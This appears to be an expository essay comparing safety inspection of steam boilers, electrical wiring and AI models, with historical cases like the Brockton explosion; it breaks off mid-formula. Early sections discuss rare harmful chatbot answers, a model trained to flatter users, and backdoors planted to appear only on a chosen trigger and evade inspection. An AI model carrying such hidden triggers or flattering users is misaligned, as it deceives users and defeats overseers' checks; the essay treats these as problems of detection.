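# Inspecting for latent defects and for input-triggered failures: boilers, wiring, software and AI

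## Faults, triggers and failures: the ideas the cases need

Safety inspection means examining a system for dangers before they hurt anyone. It developed around physical equipment. In the nineteenth century, insurers sent inspectors into steam boilers to look for damaged metal. Insurers, regulators and customers now want similar assurance about software and artificial intelligence (AI), which fail in ways that damaged metal does not. This difference affects how much an inspector can conclude from finding nothing wrong.

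An inspector inside a cold, empty boiler finds a plate that has lost much of its metal to corrosion. The plate has not failed yet, and the boiler ran last week and might run next week. But anyone can measure the thin plate, and the owner can replace it before lighting the fire again.

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages (prompts) with text from an AI model. Suppose that before releasing one, its developer sends it a thousand prompts asking how to make a poisonous gas, and it declines every time. After release it receives millions of prompts, and it answers one of them with the instructions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes this gap in scale. Developers typically test with hundreds to thousands of prompts, while released systems handle billions a day. If one prompt in a million triggers the bad answer, a test of a thousand prompts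 has about one chance in a thousand of including one, while a billion prompts will include about a thousand.

A boiler's danger is usually described as a state and a chatbot's as a response. This is roughly right, though it makes the two dangers look more different than they are. A thin boiler plate is just as thin when the fire is out as when the boiler is under steam, so the natural check is a state inspection, in which someone examines what the boiler is made of. A chatbot's harmful answer exists only when the right prompt arrives, and at any other time there seems to be nothing to find. The natural check is therefore a response test, in which someone sends the chatbot inputs and looks at what comes back.

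### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines several terms that are useful here. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault is *active* when it produces an error and *dormant* otherwise.

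Suppose a program reports the average delay on a railway line by adding up the day's delays and dividing by the number of trains. The programmer forgot that the number might be zero. The missing check is the fault, and it lies dormant on any day when a train runs. On a day with no trains, the program divides by zero and stores a meaningless value, which is the error. A failure occurs if the station's display shows that value to passengers. If a late train runs after all and the program overwrites the value before anyone asks for it, the error disappears and no failure occurs.

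The count of zero is the trigger, which the taxonomy calls the activation pattern. The trigger itself is not a fault, since it is normal for no trains to run on a Sunday. But when someone sends an input to do damage, Avizienis and colleagues count the input as a fault too, an external one, and they call the internal weakness that lets it do harm a vulnerability.

These terms also fit the boiler. The thin plate is a fault (the taxonomy has a class for natural deterioration inside a system), which is dormant while the boiler is cold and is activated by steam pressure. A latent defect, the inspector's term for a physical flaw that has not yet caused harm, is one kind of dormant fault. The boiler and the chatbot therefore both had a dormant fault before a trigger activated it. The most likely difference between them is whether anyone can recognise the fault while it is dormant.

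### Faults that will not repeat

Avizienis and colleagues also classify faults by whether people can reproduce their activation. A fault is *solid* (or hard) if its activation is reproducible, so that the same input gives the same error, and *elusive* (or soft) if people cannot reproduce its activation systematically. Elusive faults include those that make some memory chips corrupt data only when they hold certain patterns, and those that make some systems go wrong only when the load passes a certain level and the timing becomes marginal.

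Most of the development faults that remain in large, complex software are elusive, according to the taxonomy, because they depend on rare combinations of the system's internal state and the requests that reach it. This is roughly what one would expect, since ordinary testing finds the solid faults and programmers remove them, leaving those that testing tends to miss. A technician who hears of a failure, repeats the steps and sees nothing has therefore learned little, but may easily take the result as proof that the system is sound.

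A chatbot failure may not recur even when testers know the trigger. Most chatbots choose each piece of text partly at random from a set of likely continuations, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on another. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the harmful answer the prompt's *elicitation probability*, and they found many prompts with a probability above zero but below 1%. If the probability is 1%, a tester who sends the prompt fifty times has about a 60% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

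### The glass that has not broken

An object can be dangerous without doing anything. Philosophers call this kind of property a *disposition*. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is the fragility of a glass that would shatter if struck. Being struck is the stimulus condition, shattering is the manifestation, and the causal basis is whatever in the glass's microstructure would, together with the blow, make it shatter. The glass is fragile even if it sits on a shelf for a century and never breaks.

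In these terms, the contrast between a state and a response mostly disappears. The boiler has a disposition to burst under pressure, and the basis of that disposition is its thin metal. The AI model has a disposition to give a harmful answer to a certain prompt, and the basis is its weights, the numbers from which a computer calculates every answer. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next unless the developer retrains the model, so they are as much a lasting state as the thickness of a plate.

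Philosophers' puzzle cases about dispositions sound odd but are useful to inspectors. The simplest theory holds that a thing has a disposition if and only if it would show the manifestation if the stimulus came. Against this, C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire connected to a device that makes the wire live when it detects an approaching conductor. Current flows when someone touches the wire, although it was dead until then. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead whenever anyone touches it, so that it passes every touch test. Other philosophers described a fragile glass in thick packing. The glass survives being struck because the packing absorbs the blow, but it is as fragile as before.

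Some philosophers reply that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only when struck without its packing. Both views lead to the same practical advice, which is to specify the surroundings a verdict covers. Engineers deliberately add protection that works like this packing. An interlock, for example, is a device that blocks the harmful result whatever the rest of the system does, so a machine with a good interlock can pass every response test while the fault remains.

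Dispositions also come in degrees. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which it is struck. But there are infinitely many possible cases, some matter more than others, and nobody has a clear rule for counting them. The chatbot raises the same problem, because a failure rate of one prompt in a million means nothing until someone specifies which prompts are being counted.

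### What weights are, and why having them all is not enough

If the basis of a model's behaviour is a list of numbers, and the developer owns the whole list, why not just read it?

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) uses small networks that play Atari video games. To its user, each network is a list of about 14,000 numbers. The network takes in the 128 values in the game console's memory. Each of the 64 units in the first layer multiplies all 128 values by its own weights, adds up the results along with a constant, and compresses the total into the range from −1 to 1. A second layer of 64 units does the same to the outputs of the first. A final layer turns those into 18 scores, one for each action the player could take, and the program takes the action with the highest score. Language models have more elaborate parts, but they also work by multiplying and adding with stored weights,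 and even a small language model has hundreds of millions of weights.

A training program, not a person, set those numbers by adjusting them over ten million steps of play towards values that earned more points. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. There is therefore no design drawing to check the finished list against.

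A single weight in a neural network also means little on its own. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) shows this with two small networks. Reordering their internal units and flipping the signs of half of those units changed every weight in the list, but the networks still computed exactly the same thing. A boiler plate's thickness is a fact about that plate alone, whereas a weight's contribution depends on all the others around it. The sure way to learn what the whole list does with a given input is to carry out the arithmetic for that input, which is a response test.

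Shortcuts may exist, and researchers have started asking AI models to look for them. Liu and Yang built networks that predict deaths among simulated patients, and planted a relationship in most of them, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes a threshold. Given only the weights, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights it became unreliable, finding one type of relationship in only one of three runs. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did equally well when the tool hid the weights and returned only the network's predictions.

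So in that experiment, access to the numbers added nothing to what could be learned by asking the network questions. But the planted relationships affected broad ranges of patients, so almost any sensible set of questions would reveal them. A behaviour that needs one particular input is much harder to find by asking. Watching a model's internal activity as it works has the same limit. *Weight Oracles* (2026) notes that such methods cannot detect hidden behaviours unless the investigator knows which inputs to try. This makes backdoors hard to find, because they are behaviours that someone has planted in a model to appear only on a chosen trigger.

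Kundu's results are a little more encouraging about reading weights directly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was asked which of two language models, each with about 270 million weights, had learned to flatter its users. Given the models' vocabulary, it was right in all six attempts, whereas GPT-6 Astra had failed all four attempts in an earlier study. But when Kundu asked what text three other networks had learned from, Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, though only one of the three had learned from English. The weights hold the information, but trying to read it out sometimes produces a confident guess instead.

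### Three questions for an inspector

An inspector can put three questions to any of these systems, from a boiler to an AI model.

While nothing is going wrong, the danger in a boiler lies in a place that an inspector can mark with chalk, and the danger in the railway program lies in a missing line of code. In an AI model, the location can depend on who is looking. The earlier study that Kundu replicated had found that a small language model kept repeating itself until it ran out of room. GPT-6 Astra traced this to two layers deep inside the model, edited 0.016% of the weights, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Claude, working on the same model, left those layers alone and made its changes at the output end, raising the score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%. Both repairs worked even though they were in different places, which makes it hard to identify a single fault.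 The word "adjudged" in the 2004 definition therefore fits, because a fault is the cause at which the investigators decide to stop.

*Can anyone recognise it by looking?* An inspector needs access to the basis of the danger and some knowledge that connects what they see with the harm. A boiler inspector has both for corrosion, but not for every crack. A reviewer of ordinary software can read the code but can only sometimes foresee what it will do. The owner of an AI model has complete access to it but very little of the connecting knowledge. For this reason, practically all useful safety assessments of AI systems examined behaviour as of March 2026, according to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026). The weight-reading experiments that came later that year used networks far smaller than a commercial chatbot, so they do little to change that judgement.

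A passed test can show more about untested conditions in a physical system than in an AI model. If a boiler holds at a high pressure, there is good reason to expect that, on that day, it would hold at every lower one. Proof loads, which are test loads above the working load, rely on this. Prompts have no such order, so safely answering any one prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will answer all the others safely. Trying every input is generally impractical, as Avizienis and colleagues point out, so the value of a test depends on its *coverage*, meaning how well the tested situations represent those the system will meet in use.

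Statistics can partly make up for a lack of order among inputs. If a thousand prompts drawn at random from real use all get safe answers, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At a billion prompts a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean three million failures a day.

Jones and colleagues get more out of the same thousand prompts by measuring each one's elicitation probability *p* instead of recording a pass or a fail. They convert *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Write Q(*n*) for the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Among the riskiest prompts, Q(*n*) follows nearly a straight line against the logarithm of *n*:

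−log *n* = *a*·Q(*n*) + *b*

The method fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extends the line to a much larger *n*. From tests of 900 prompts, 86% of the forecasts of misuse at 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A test that finds no failures can therefore give some information about prompts that nobody sent. However, the forecast assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same population and that attackers do not adapt. It gives no warning of a trigger unlike anything in the test.

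A passed test also doesn't show why the system passed. Barez and colleagues note that two models can give identical answers while one relies on a sound method and the other on a shortcut that fails in unfamiliar conditions. Once a developer updates the weights, the old results describe an earlier model, just as a boiler certificate describes the plates as they were before another year of corrosion.

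## Steam boilers: what Hartford's inspectors could and could not find

From 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, in Connecticut, sold insurance against boiler explosions and sent its own inspectors to examine the boilers it covered. A common factory boiler was a steel cylinder lying on its side above a brick furnace. Water filled most of the cylinder, dozens of tubes carried hot gases through the water, and steam collected at the top. Boilermakers made the cylinder by rolling flat plates into rings and riveting the edges together.

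### What an inspector did

On some visits, the inspector examined the boiler while it was in steam. He walked round it, looked for leaks at the seams and tube ends, and tested the fittings. J. M. Allen, Hartford's president, wrote in a letter that the trade weekly American Machinist printed in December 1897 that these external visits were meant to see that "gages, safety valves and all attachments were in proper working order".

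Before an internal inspection, the owner put out the fire, let the boiler cool, drained the water and washed out the mud. This preparation has changed little since. The Connecticut Department of Public Safety's *Boiler Design, Construction, Installation, Repair, Use and Operation* (2015) requires owners to take off the manhole covers, lift out the grates and remove any brickwork the inspector wants out of the way. Ontario's safety regulator, TSSA (2025), also wants grease and built-up paint removed from the old riveted boilers it still inspects.

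A report from Hartford Steam Boiler (1907) to the city of Fort Worth, Texas, shows what an inspector looked for inside a boiler. T. P. Ware examined two of the city's boilers that October. Inside, he found the plates, end plates and tubes free from scale, and saw no corrosion or pitting and no distress in the seams. He judged the bracing "sound and taut" and found the openings to the fittings clear. Outside, he found tight tube ends, working appliances and no leaks.

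Inspectors also tapped the plates with a hammer, because thin or cracked metal rings differently from good metal. In February 1869 one inspector's hammer went straight through a corroded plate. Hartford's president described this in a report to the directors, which appeared in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* (1869). Inspectors that February also found 14 pressure gauges out of order, eight of them dangerously so, and 22 overloaded safety valves. A safety valve is a lid that a weight or spring holds shut until the steam reaches a set pressure and lifts it, so hanging extra weight on it lets the pressure climb higher. On one boiler, corrosion had stuck the valve in its seat.

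The last step, on a minority of boilers, was a water-pressure test.

### How a boiler loses strength

Connecticut's rules for older boilers calculate the highest pressure a shell may carry from its weakest part:

*P* = (*TS* × *t* × *E*) / (*R* × *FS*)

*TS* is the tensile strength of the steel, *t* the thickness of the plate and *R* the inside radius of the shell. *E* is the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of that of solid plate. *FS* is the factor of safety. Without it, the formula gives the pressure at which the shell should burst.

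Connecticut assumes 55,000 pounds per square inch (psi) for steel of unknown strength, and a seam with two rows of rivets keeps perhaps 70% of the plate's strength. On those figures, a boiler shell 72 inches across with plates 3/8 of an inch thick should burst at about 400 psi, and a factor of safety of five would limit its working pressure to 80 psi.

Corrosion reduces *t*. If it eats away half the metal along the seam, the bursting pressure falls to about 200 psi. Grooving is corrosion along a narrow line, usually where the plate bends slightly each time the pressure changes. It removes little metal overall, but all from one place, and the bending and corrosion speed each other up.

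Scale is the mineral crust that hard water leaves behind. It removes no metal, but it keeps the water from cooling the plate. The fire then heats the plate until the steel softens and bulges, which inspectors recorded as a burned plate or a furnace out of shape. Inspectors counted scale because it is a latent defect that does damage by causing another.

### What the monthly counts were good for

Hartford added up its inspectors' findings every month. Hartford Steam Boiler's *The Locomotive*, the company's magazine, published the totals for November 1889 in its issue of January 1890. They are set beside the figures for February 1869 here:

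| | February 1869 | November 1889 |
|---|---|---|
| Boilers examined or visited | 332 | 9,204 |
| Internal inspections | 84 | 3,552 |
| Water-pressure tests | 18 | 640 |
| Defects | 226 | 8,746 |
| Dangerous defects | 26 | 681 |
| Boilers unfit for further use | 4 | 36 |

The 1889 inspectors found 681 dangerous defects but condemned only 36 boilers, so owners could presumably repair most of the defects. In 1869 Hartford insured no boiler until the owner had put it in good order. The company could also compare its tables of defects with its losses. In February 1869, one of the about 2,500 boilers under its care suffered slight damage. Because Hartford kept seeing the same defects, it could tell boilermakers what to change. Its specifications for steel set a maximum strength of 65,000 psi for plates exposed to the fire, because stronger steel was usually too brittle for the rough handling in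 a boiler shop.

In both months, inspectors found about one dangerous defect for every 13 boilers. That may be a coincidence, since the inspectors decided what counted as dangerous and examined most of the boilers only from the outside.

The same issue of the magazine lists 17 boiler explosions across the country in November 1889, which killed at least 14 people. One was in a new locomotive on its first trip out of the workshop. Another happened while two men were trying out a boiler they had agreed to buy. The list doesn't separate insurer-inspected boilers from uninspected ones, so it can't show how many explosions inspection prevented. The monthly totals are also incomplete, because they count only what inspectors found.

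### The water test as a proof load

Suppose a boiler works at 100 psi. The owner fills it to the top with cold water, and a pump raises the pressure to 150 psi while the inspector watches for leaks and bulges. Water hardly compresses, so if a seam fails, water squirts out but the boiler doesn't explode.

The stress in every plate and rivet rises in proportion to the pressure. If nothing gives way at the test pressure of 150 psi, then at 100 psi that day each part carries two-thirds of the stress it has just survived. The inspector does not need to know whether the boiler has flaws or where they are. This test is the only step in the inspection that covers defects nobody has thought of.

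But the margin is smaller than it sounds. Suppose a crack grows into the plate of the 72-inch shell along a line clear of the rivet holes. Ignoring bending, the steel must be (150 × 36) / 55,000, or about 0.098 inches, thick to hold 150 psi. The plate was originally 0.375 inches thick, so a crack could cut nearly three-quarters of the way through it and the boiler would still pass the test. To hold 100 psi in ordinary use, the steel must be about 0.065 inches thick. Passing the test therefore shows that the crack can grow at least another thirtieth of an inch before the boiler bursts in ordinary use, but not how long that will take.

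This is why regulators repeat the test and do not rely on it alone. TSSA expects a water test every two years for a riveted boiler and every five for a welded one. US railway rules require one every year, at 25% above working pressure. English's *Hydrostatic Testing of Steam Locomotive Boilers*, a memo from an official to inspectors, quotes the companion rule that the boiler's interior must be examined at the same time. Hartford complained in 1869 that state and city laws required only the water test, and that its inspectors kept finding scale and corrosion in places that enforced those laws. Hartford had a commercial interest in promoting inspections, but the arithmetic supports its complaint.

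Raising the test pressure would widen the margin over working pressure, but two Australian engineers, Barraclough and Gibson (1911), argued in *Boiler explosions as affected by unsymmetrical riveted joints* that a high test pressure would rarely break a cracked seam and would usually just make the crack worse. They recommended testing new boilers at no more than 50% above working pressure and used ones at no more than 25% above.

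The test also doesn't measure how strong the metal is when hot. Steel loses most of its strength as it approaches red heat, but the test uses cool water in a boiler with no fire. Connecticut suggests water of at least 70°F and allows no more than 160°F.

### The crack under the lap

On 22 November 1897, a Hartford inspector named Patrick Shields was making external inspections of insured boilers in Rochester, New York. He had been in the boiler room of the Graves Elevator Works for less than five minutes, and was talking with the fireman, when the boiler exploded and killed them both. The boiler was four years old and running at its usual 90 psi. Its makers had a good reputation and had tested samples of the plates.

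Hartford's chief inspector examined the fragments and blamed a crack inside a *lap joint*, a seam in which rivets hold the overlapping edges of two plates together. Such a crack starts on a face where the plates touch. The inner plate hides it from anyone inside the boiler, and the outer surface looks whole until the crack breaks through. Allen thought no inspection, "save cutting the boiler to pieces", could have found it.

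Hartford already knew about these cracks. It had twice published an article on a cracked piece of plate cut from a working boiler that everyone believed to be sound. When someone broke the plate along the crack, the surface was almost entirely black, which meant the crack was old. The metal had still been holding only at bright spots every two or three inches.

The worst case was in Brockton, Massachusetts, where a boiler at the R. B. Grover shoe factory exploded just before eight in the morning on 20 March 1905, with about 400 people at work. Part of the building collapsed and burned, 58 people died and 117 were injured. Hartford had inspected and insured the boiler since its construction in 1891, when it withstood a 150 psi water test. An inspector went inside on 28 December 1904, found no defects and pronounced it perfectly safe. *The Locomotive* published Hartford's account in April 1905,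 and *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010), a thread on a railway-preservation forum, reproduces it.

Hartford concluded that a lap-joint crack had caused the explosion, and pointed out that nobody could prove the crack existed at the December inspection. It almost certainly did, because the boiler stood idle from that inspection until the day before the explosion, according to the company's records and the factory's employees. These cracks grow as the pressure rises and falls, so they grow little in a cold boiler.

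Hartford was defending its own inspector, so its claim that the crack was impossible to find deserves some suspicion. The experts who agreed with it at the inquest, two state boiler inspectors and three from insurance companies, all had the same interest. Canavan, in the local history *The Grover Disaster*, suggests instead that the factory had added a fourth floor and overworked a boiler meant for three. That explanation fits poorly with the fact that the boiler had been out of use for weeks.

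The best evidence in Hartford's favor comes from Barraclough and Gibson, who had no stake in Brockton. They studied an Australian locomotive boiler that had burst along a lap joint, and suspected that the matching joint on the other side was also cracking. They examined that joint from the inside and at first saw nothing wrong, but after a couple of hours they found one spot where a fine steel point would just enter a groove. Workers then removed the plate covering the joint. The marks underneath looked so ordinary that the two engineers decided the crack could not have gone far, even though they were looking for one there. When the plate was put in a hydraulic press, it turned out to be cracked from end to end, almost through to the outer skin.

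Barraclough and Gibson also explained why the crack starts where it does. The two plates in a lap joint are pulled along lines one plate thickness apart, which tends to bend the joint until the plates line up. For a pull *F* on a length *b* of plate of thickness *t*, the direct stress is *F*/*bt*. Each plate takes a bending moment of about *Ft*/2, which adds a surface stress of 6(*Ft*/2)/*bt*², or 3*F*/*bt*. The total stress at the edge of the overlap is therefore about four times the direct stress. Pits and shallow grooves form there as the boiler flexes, and a hair-thin crack opens at the bottom of one of them.

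### How many broken bolts a hammer finds

Missed cracks usually came to light through explosions, so nobody could say what share of cracks inspectors missed. Someone did measure the share of defects missed in another part of the boiler.

The firebox of a locomotive is a steel box inside the boiler, with a layer of water around it. Hundreds of short *staybolts* cross the water and stop the pressure from pushing the inner and outer plates apart. To test one, an inspector inside the firebox held a hammer against the end of the bolt while another man tapped the outer end. If the bolt was whole, the inside man felt the blow. The boiler had to be under some water pressure to separate the ends of a broken bolt, which could otherwise touch and pass the blow on. In doubtful cases the inside man might hold a steel punch between his front teeth and the bolt instead of using the hammer.

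Charles McShane described a trial of this method in an 1899 book on locomotives, and Bruce Babcock reports it in the magazine Farm Collector. Inspectors hammer-tested the staybolts of 13 locomotives, and then workers drilled a small hole into the outer end of each bolt. If a crack crossed the hole, water ran out. The hammer test revealed 440 broken or partly broken bolts, and drilling revealed 619 more.

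The detection rate, or the share of real defects that a method finds, was at most about 42% here (440 out of 1,059), since the drill will have missed any break that did not reach the hole. If that rate applied to every bolt, a firebox with one broken bolt would have a 58% chance of a clean report.

In the hardest of the tests, three inspectors took turns on the same boiler, with as much time as they wanted and knowing that the bolts would be drilled afterward. They found four broken bolts. Drilling revealed another 46 that were only partly broken, so the three inspectors together had found 8% of the total. Repeating an inspection helps when the misses come from carelessness or bad luck. But a partly broken bolt still transmits the hammer blow, whichever inspector strikes it, so a fourth inspector would probably not have helped much.

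The remedy was to leave a *telltale hole* in the end of each bolt, so that a crack reaching the hole lets out a jet of steam that anyone nearby can see. US steamboat rules required the holes by 1911. Present US railway rules require them on short staybolts, along with regular hammer tests, and require a boiler to be taken out of service if it has more than four broken staybolts, or two within 24 inches of each other. The holes must also be kept clear. Babcock has seen locomotives on which wasps had plugged every hole with mud.

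A detection rate applies only to vessels that somebody inspects. In April 2017 a steam vessel at the Loy-Lange Box Company in St. Louis exploded, flew out of the building and came down through the roof of another business. Four people died. The vessel had failed from ordinary corrosion, the kind of defect that state inspection handles best. CSB's *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022) found that the company had known about corrosion in the vessel since 2004 and that the city, which was responsible for inspecting it, had never done so. A repair firm replaced part of the bottom in 2012 but left thinned steel around the new patch, and the inspector who approved the repair did not notice.

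### Changing the joint

Instead of the lap joint, which hid the crack, boilermakers could use a *butt joint*, in which the plates meet edge to edge and riveted cover strips hold them together. The two plates then pull in line, which removes most of the bending. Boilermakers had used butt joints on steam drums since the nineteenth century, but lap joints were slightly cheaper, and Barraclough and Gibson guessed that three-quarters of the boilers in use in 1911 still had them.

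After the Brockton explosion, the district attorney found nobody criminally responsible, but said that whoever had devised this type of boiler was morally responsible. A second Massachusetts boiler exploded in Lynn on 6 December 1906, before the factory had started work that morning. According to Austin (2012), in *The Lynn Boiler Explosion Dec. 6, 1906*, the explosion caused so much alarm that the governor raised boiler safety in his January 1907 address. That year the state passed a boiler law that created a Board of Boiler Rules. The Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act To Require Boiler Insurance Companies To Make A Detailed Return* (1907) proposed requiring insurers to report their inspections to the state police.

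The Massachusetts General Court's statute *Board of boiler rules* reserves seats on the present board for boiler users, manufacturers and insurers, and for an operating engineer. John A. Stevens, a former member of the board, chaired the committee that wrote a national boiler code for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, according to *Invention & Technology*. The society published the code in 1915.

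Lap joints already in service were harder to deal with. Connecticut limits a boiler with a lengthwise lap joint to a working life of 30 years if it runs above 50 psi, and requires its owner to retire the shell at once if anyone finds a crack along the seam. Patching is illegal. The state also describes a way to reveal a hidden crack. The inspector has a slot cut into the outer face of the seam, two-thirds of the way through the plate, where a crack would run. A crack growing from the hidden face then has to cross only the remaining third to reach the slot, where it leaks during a water test. The owner leaves the slot open afterwards so that a later crack will leak too. The warning therefore comes while most of the plate is still whole, rather than in the last tenth of an inch of metal, as in the earlier calculation.

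In the forum thread on Brockton, Jim Templin blames the cracks on punched rivet holes rather than on the lap joint. He argues that punching hardens the surrounding steel, which then cracks, and that drilling avoids the problem. He says that British inspectors knew this by the 1870s and that British makers went on building lap-jointed boilers safely. He also reports that years of searching have turned up no lap-seam explosion in a small boiler with an internal firebox. Hartford's theory in 1897 was that workers started the crack in the shop by hammering the cold plate edges into shape. Barraclough and Gibson thought that hammering, bending or punching might each start a crack that the flexing then deepened, which seems the most likely explanation.

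Templin also offers a reason the rule targeted the joint anyway. An inspector looking at a finished boiler can see at a glance which kind of joint it has, but can't tell whether the holes were punched or drilled. In practice, builders who used the newer joint had stopped using plain punched holes. On this view, the rule condemned many sound boilers to get rid of a few bad ones that looked the same. That is crude but defensible when inspectors can't tell the two apart and a mistake can kill 58 people. The rule settles the question for a whole class of boilers at once, much as a type test does when a laboratory tests a sample on behalf of every unit of a design.

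Welding eventually removed the overlap, and X-rays let inspectors look inside the joint. *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, Brennan's centenary history of the US boiler inspectors' association, dates the first X-ray examination of welded boiler drums to the 1930s.

### Low water and stuck valves

A boiler with perfect plates can still explode. Water cools the plates next to the fire, and if the level drops too far, the exposed metal overheats and gives way at a pressure it has withstood for years. If the safety valve sticks while the fire is burning hard and nobody is drawing steam, the pressure climbs until something breaks. Both are input-triggered failures, and an inspector who visits when there is plenty of water and the pressure is moderate will see no sign of them.

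Boilermakers had an advantage because the triggers were few and well known, so they could fit a device for each. The safety valve guards against excess pressure. Connecticut requires valves large enough to release all the steam the boiler can make without letting the pressure rise more than 6% above the permitted maximum. It bans any other valve between the safety valve and the boiler, and it bans the old weighted-lever type, which owners used to overload.

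The *fusible plug* guarded against low water. It was made of tin or another metal that melts easily and set in the boiler at the lowest safe water level. The plug stays solid while water covers it. If the level falls, the plug melts, and the escaping steam lowers the pressure and alerts the engineer. Massachusetts already required one in every boiler before 1905, and the Grover factory's plug was found unmelted in the wreckage, which helped to rule out low water as the cause. On boilers that feed their own fires, an automatic cut-off now stops the fuel when the water drops to the lowest safe line.

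These devices work as interlocks, and they let an inspector guard against a trigger partly by checking a few small parts. He could not be there on the day the water ran low, but he could check beforehand that the plug was clean and the valve moved freely. Early US locomotive rules, reprinted by Farm Collector, required owners to remove the fusible plugs and clean off the scale at least once a month.

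The remaining risk came from the people running the boiler. Massachusetts covers boiler inspection and the licensing of engineers and firemen in the same chapter of its laws. A Maine bill (Maine Legislature, 1907) would have had town officers certify anyone in charge of a steam plant, provided the applicant was qualified and "of temperate habits". Connecticut requires a competent attendant to supervise every working boiler.

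Accident figures suggest that operation became the bigger problem once construction improved. Plumbing & Mechanical's *Boiler, pressure vessel accidents up 24 percent in 2000* lists low water and "operator error or poor maintenance" as by far the leading causes of US boiler accidents that year. A year later, Engineered Systems' *Boiler injuries increase in 2001* reported human error in 86% of 2,219 incidents, but that category includes faulty design and bad repairs as well as mistakes at the controls.

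An interlock can also be defeated. A traction engine that exploded in Medina, Ohio, in July 2001 had a safety valve stamped for 125 psi, but a witness had seen it ploughing at 200 psi a few weeks earlier. Technical Safety BC investigated a Canadian case in which the low-water cut-off worked correctly and shut the boiler down. An unqualified operator repeatedly reset it by hand, restarting the boiler while it was still short of water, until the metal overheated. An inspector who had tested that cut-off the day before would have correctly passed it.

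## Electrical wiring: faults that show only under load

Fire insurers faced a problem much like Hartford's when builders began wiring buildings for electricity. In 1892 the companies due to insure the coming World's Fair in Chicago considered refusing because its builders were running miles of untried wiring close to façades of jute and plaster, which burn easily. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the testing company's history of itself, says the insurers sent for William Merrill, an electrical inspector in Boston. He inspected the wiring and exhibits with the fire patrols, and the insurers then wrote the policies, at least partly because of his work.

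Merrill had already urged his employer, an association of Boston fire insurers, to test electrical equipment before the public could buy it, but the association refused. In Chicago he found backers among the insurers and some manufacturers, and in 1894 he opened the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, later Underwriters Laboratories (UL), in a room above a fire station. Its first report, in March 1894, was on an asbestos paper sold as fireproof, non-absorbent insulation. Merrill agreed that the paper was fireproof but did not accept that it was non-absorbent or an insulator.

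Electricians also had too many standards to follow. By the end of the century the United States had more than five that were nationally recognised, according to PASS, a union of aviation safety workers. Insurers, engineers and manufacturers held a joint conference to agree on one set of rules, which became the first National Electrical Code in 1897.

### Testing the product, inspecting the job

A lamp socket and the wiring of a house need different checks. A factory makes thousands of sockets in the same way, so a laboratory can test a few of them to destruction and approve the rest, which is called a type test. But an electrician puts together the wiring of a particular house only once, and can assemble approved parts dangerously, so someone has to inspect each installation, usually before the plasterers cover the cables.

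Many faults are visible at that stage. The inspector looks for insulation pierced by a nail or cut by a sharp edge, joints outside their protective boxes, and bare copper at the terminals. In an older house, the inspector also checks the fuses. A fuse is a thin strip of metal that melts when the current gets too high for the wire behind it. If someone replaces a 15-amp fuse with a 30-amp one, nothing happens until the family plugs in too many heaters. The heat in a wire rises with the square of the current, so at 30 amps the wire gives off four times as much heat as at 15, and the fuse may never melt.

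The wrong fuse is a latent defect that a person can read off a label. Other wiring defects need instruments.

### What instruments add

Insulation is meant to stop current passing between conductors that should be separate, and an electrician can measure how well it works with an insulation resistance test. The electrician turns off the supply, disconnects the appliances and applies 500 volts between, say, the live wire and the earth wire. The current that leaks through is the voltage divided by the resistance, so 500 volts drives 0.5 milliamps through a resistance of 1 megohm (a million ohms).

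A leak of half a milliamp is harmless, and it would be smaller at the normal 120 volts of a US house. But the insulation of sound, dry cable commonly measures hundreds of megohms, so a reading near 1 megohm, a common pass mark for house wiring, suggests damp, dirt or damage. Like measuring the thickness of a boiler plate, the test is useful because the reading can fall for years before anything fails.

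The high-voltage withstand test is harsher, and manufacturers mostly use it on new products. A common rule is to apply 1,000 volts plus twice the working voltage for one minute, or 1,240 volts for a 120-volt appliance. If the insulation breaks down, a large current flows and the appliance fails the test. As with a boiler's proof load, the reasoning is that insulation that has just held 1,240 volts should hold 120 volts that day. Also like a proof load, the test may cause damage. The engineers Cynthia Furse and Randy Haupt report concern in IEEE Spectrum (2001) that tests at 500 volts or more may damage the insulation of old wires.

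Both tests can miss a crack that goes right through to the copper. If one wire in a dry bundle has such a crack and the wire next to it is whole, the voltage must also get through the neighbour's insulation, which Furse and Haupt put at 0.5 to 2 millimetres thick. 1,240 volts can jump only about a fifth of a millimetre through air. The bundle therefore passes until water gets in or a second wire cracks at the same place.

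Lectromec, a wire-testing firm, uses water to find cracks in insulation. Its technicians wrap a watertight sleeve around a section of a wire bundle, pump water through it and gradually raise the voltage. The water carries current from any exposed copper, so each crack shows up as a current leak. The test measures how the wires respond to an input, but its purpose is to find a lasting defect.

### The loose joint

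No insulation test can find a loose joint, because the joint lies in the path that is supposed to carry current. Suppose an electrician leaves a terminal screw slightly slack, and the poor contact has a resistance of 0.5 ohms. The heat it produces is

*P* = *I*²*R*

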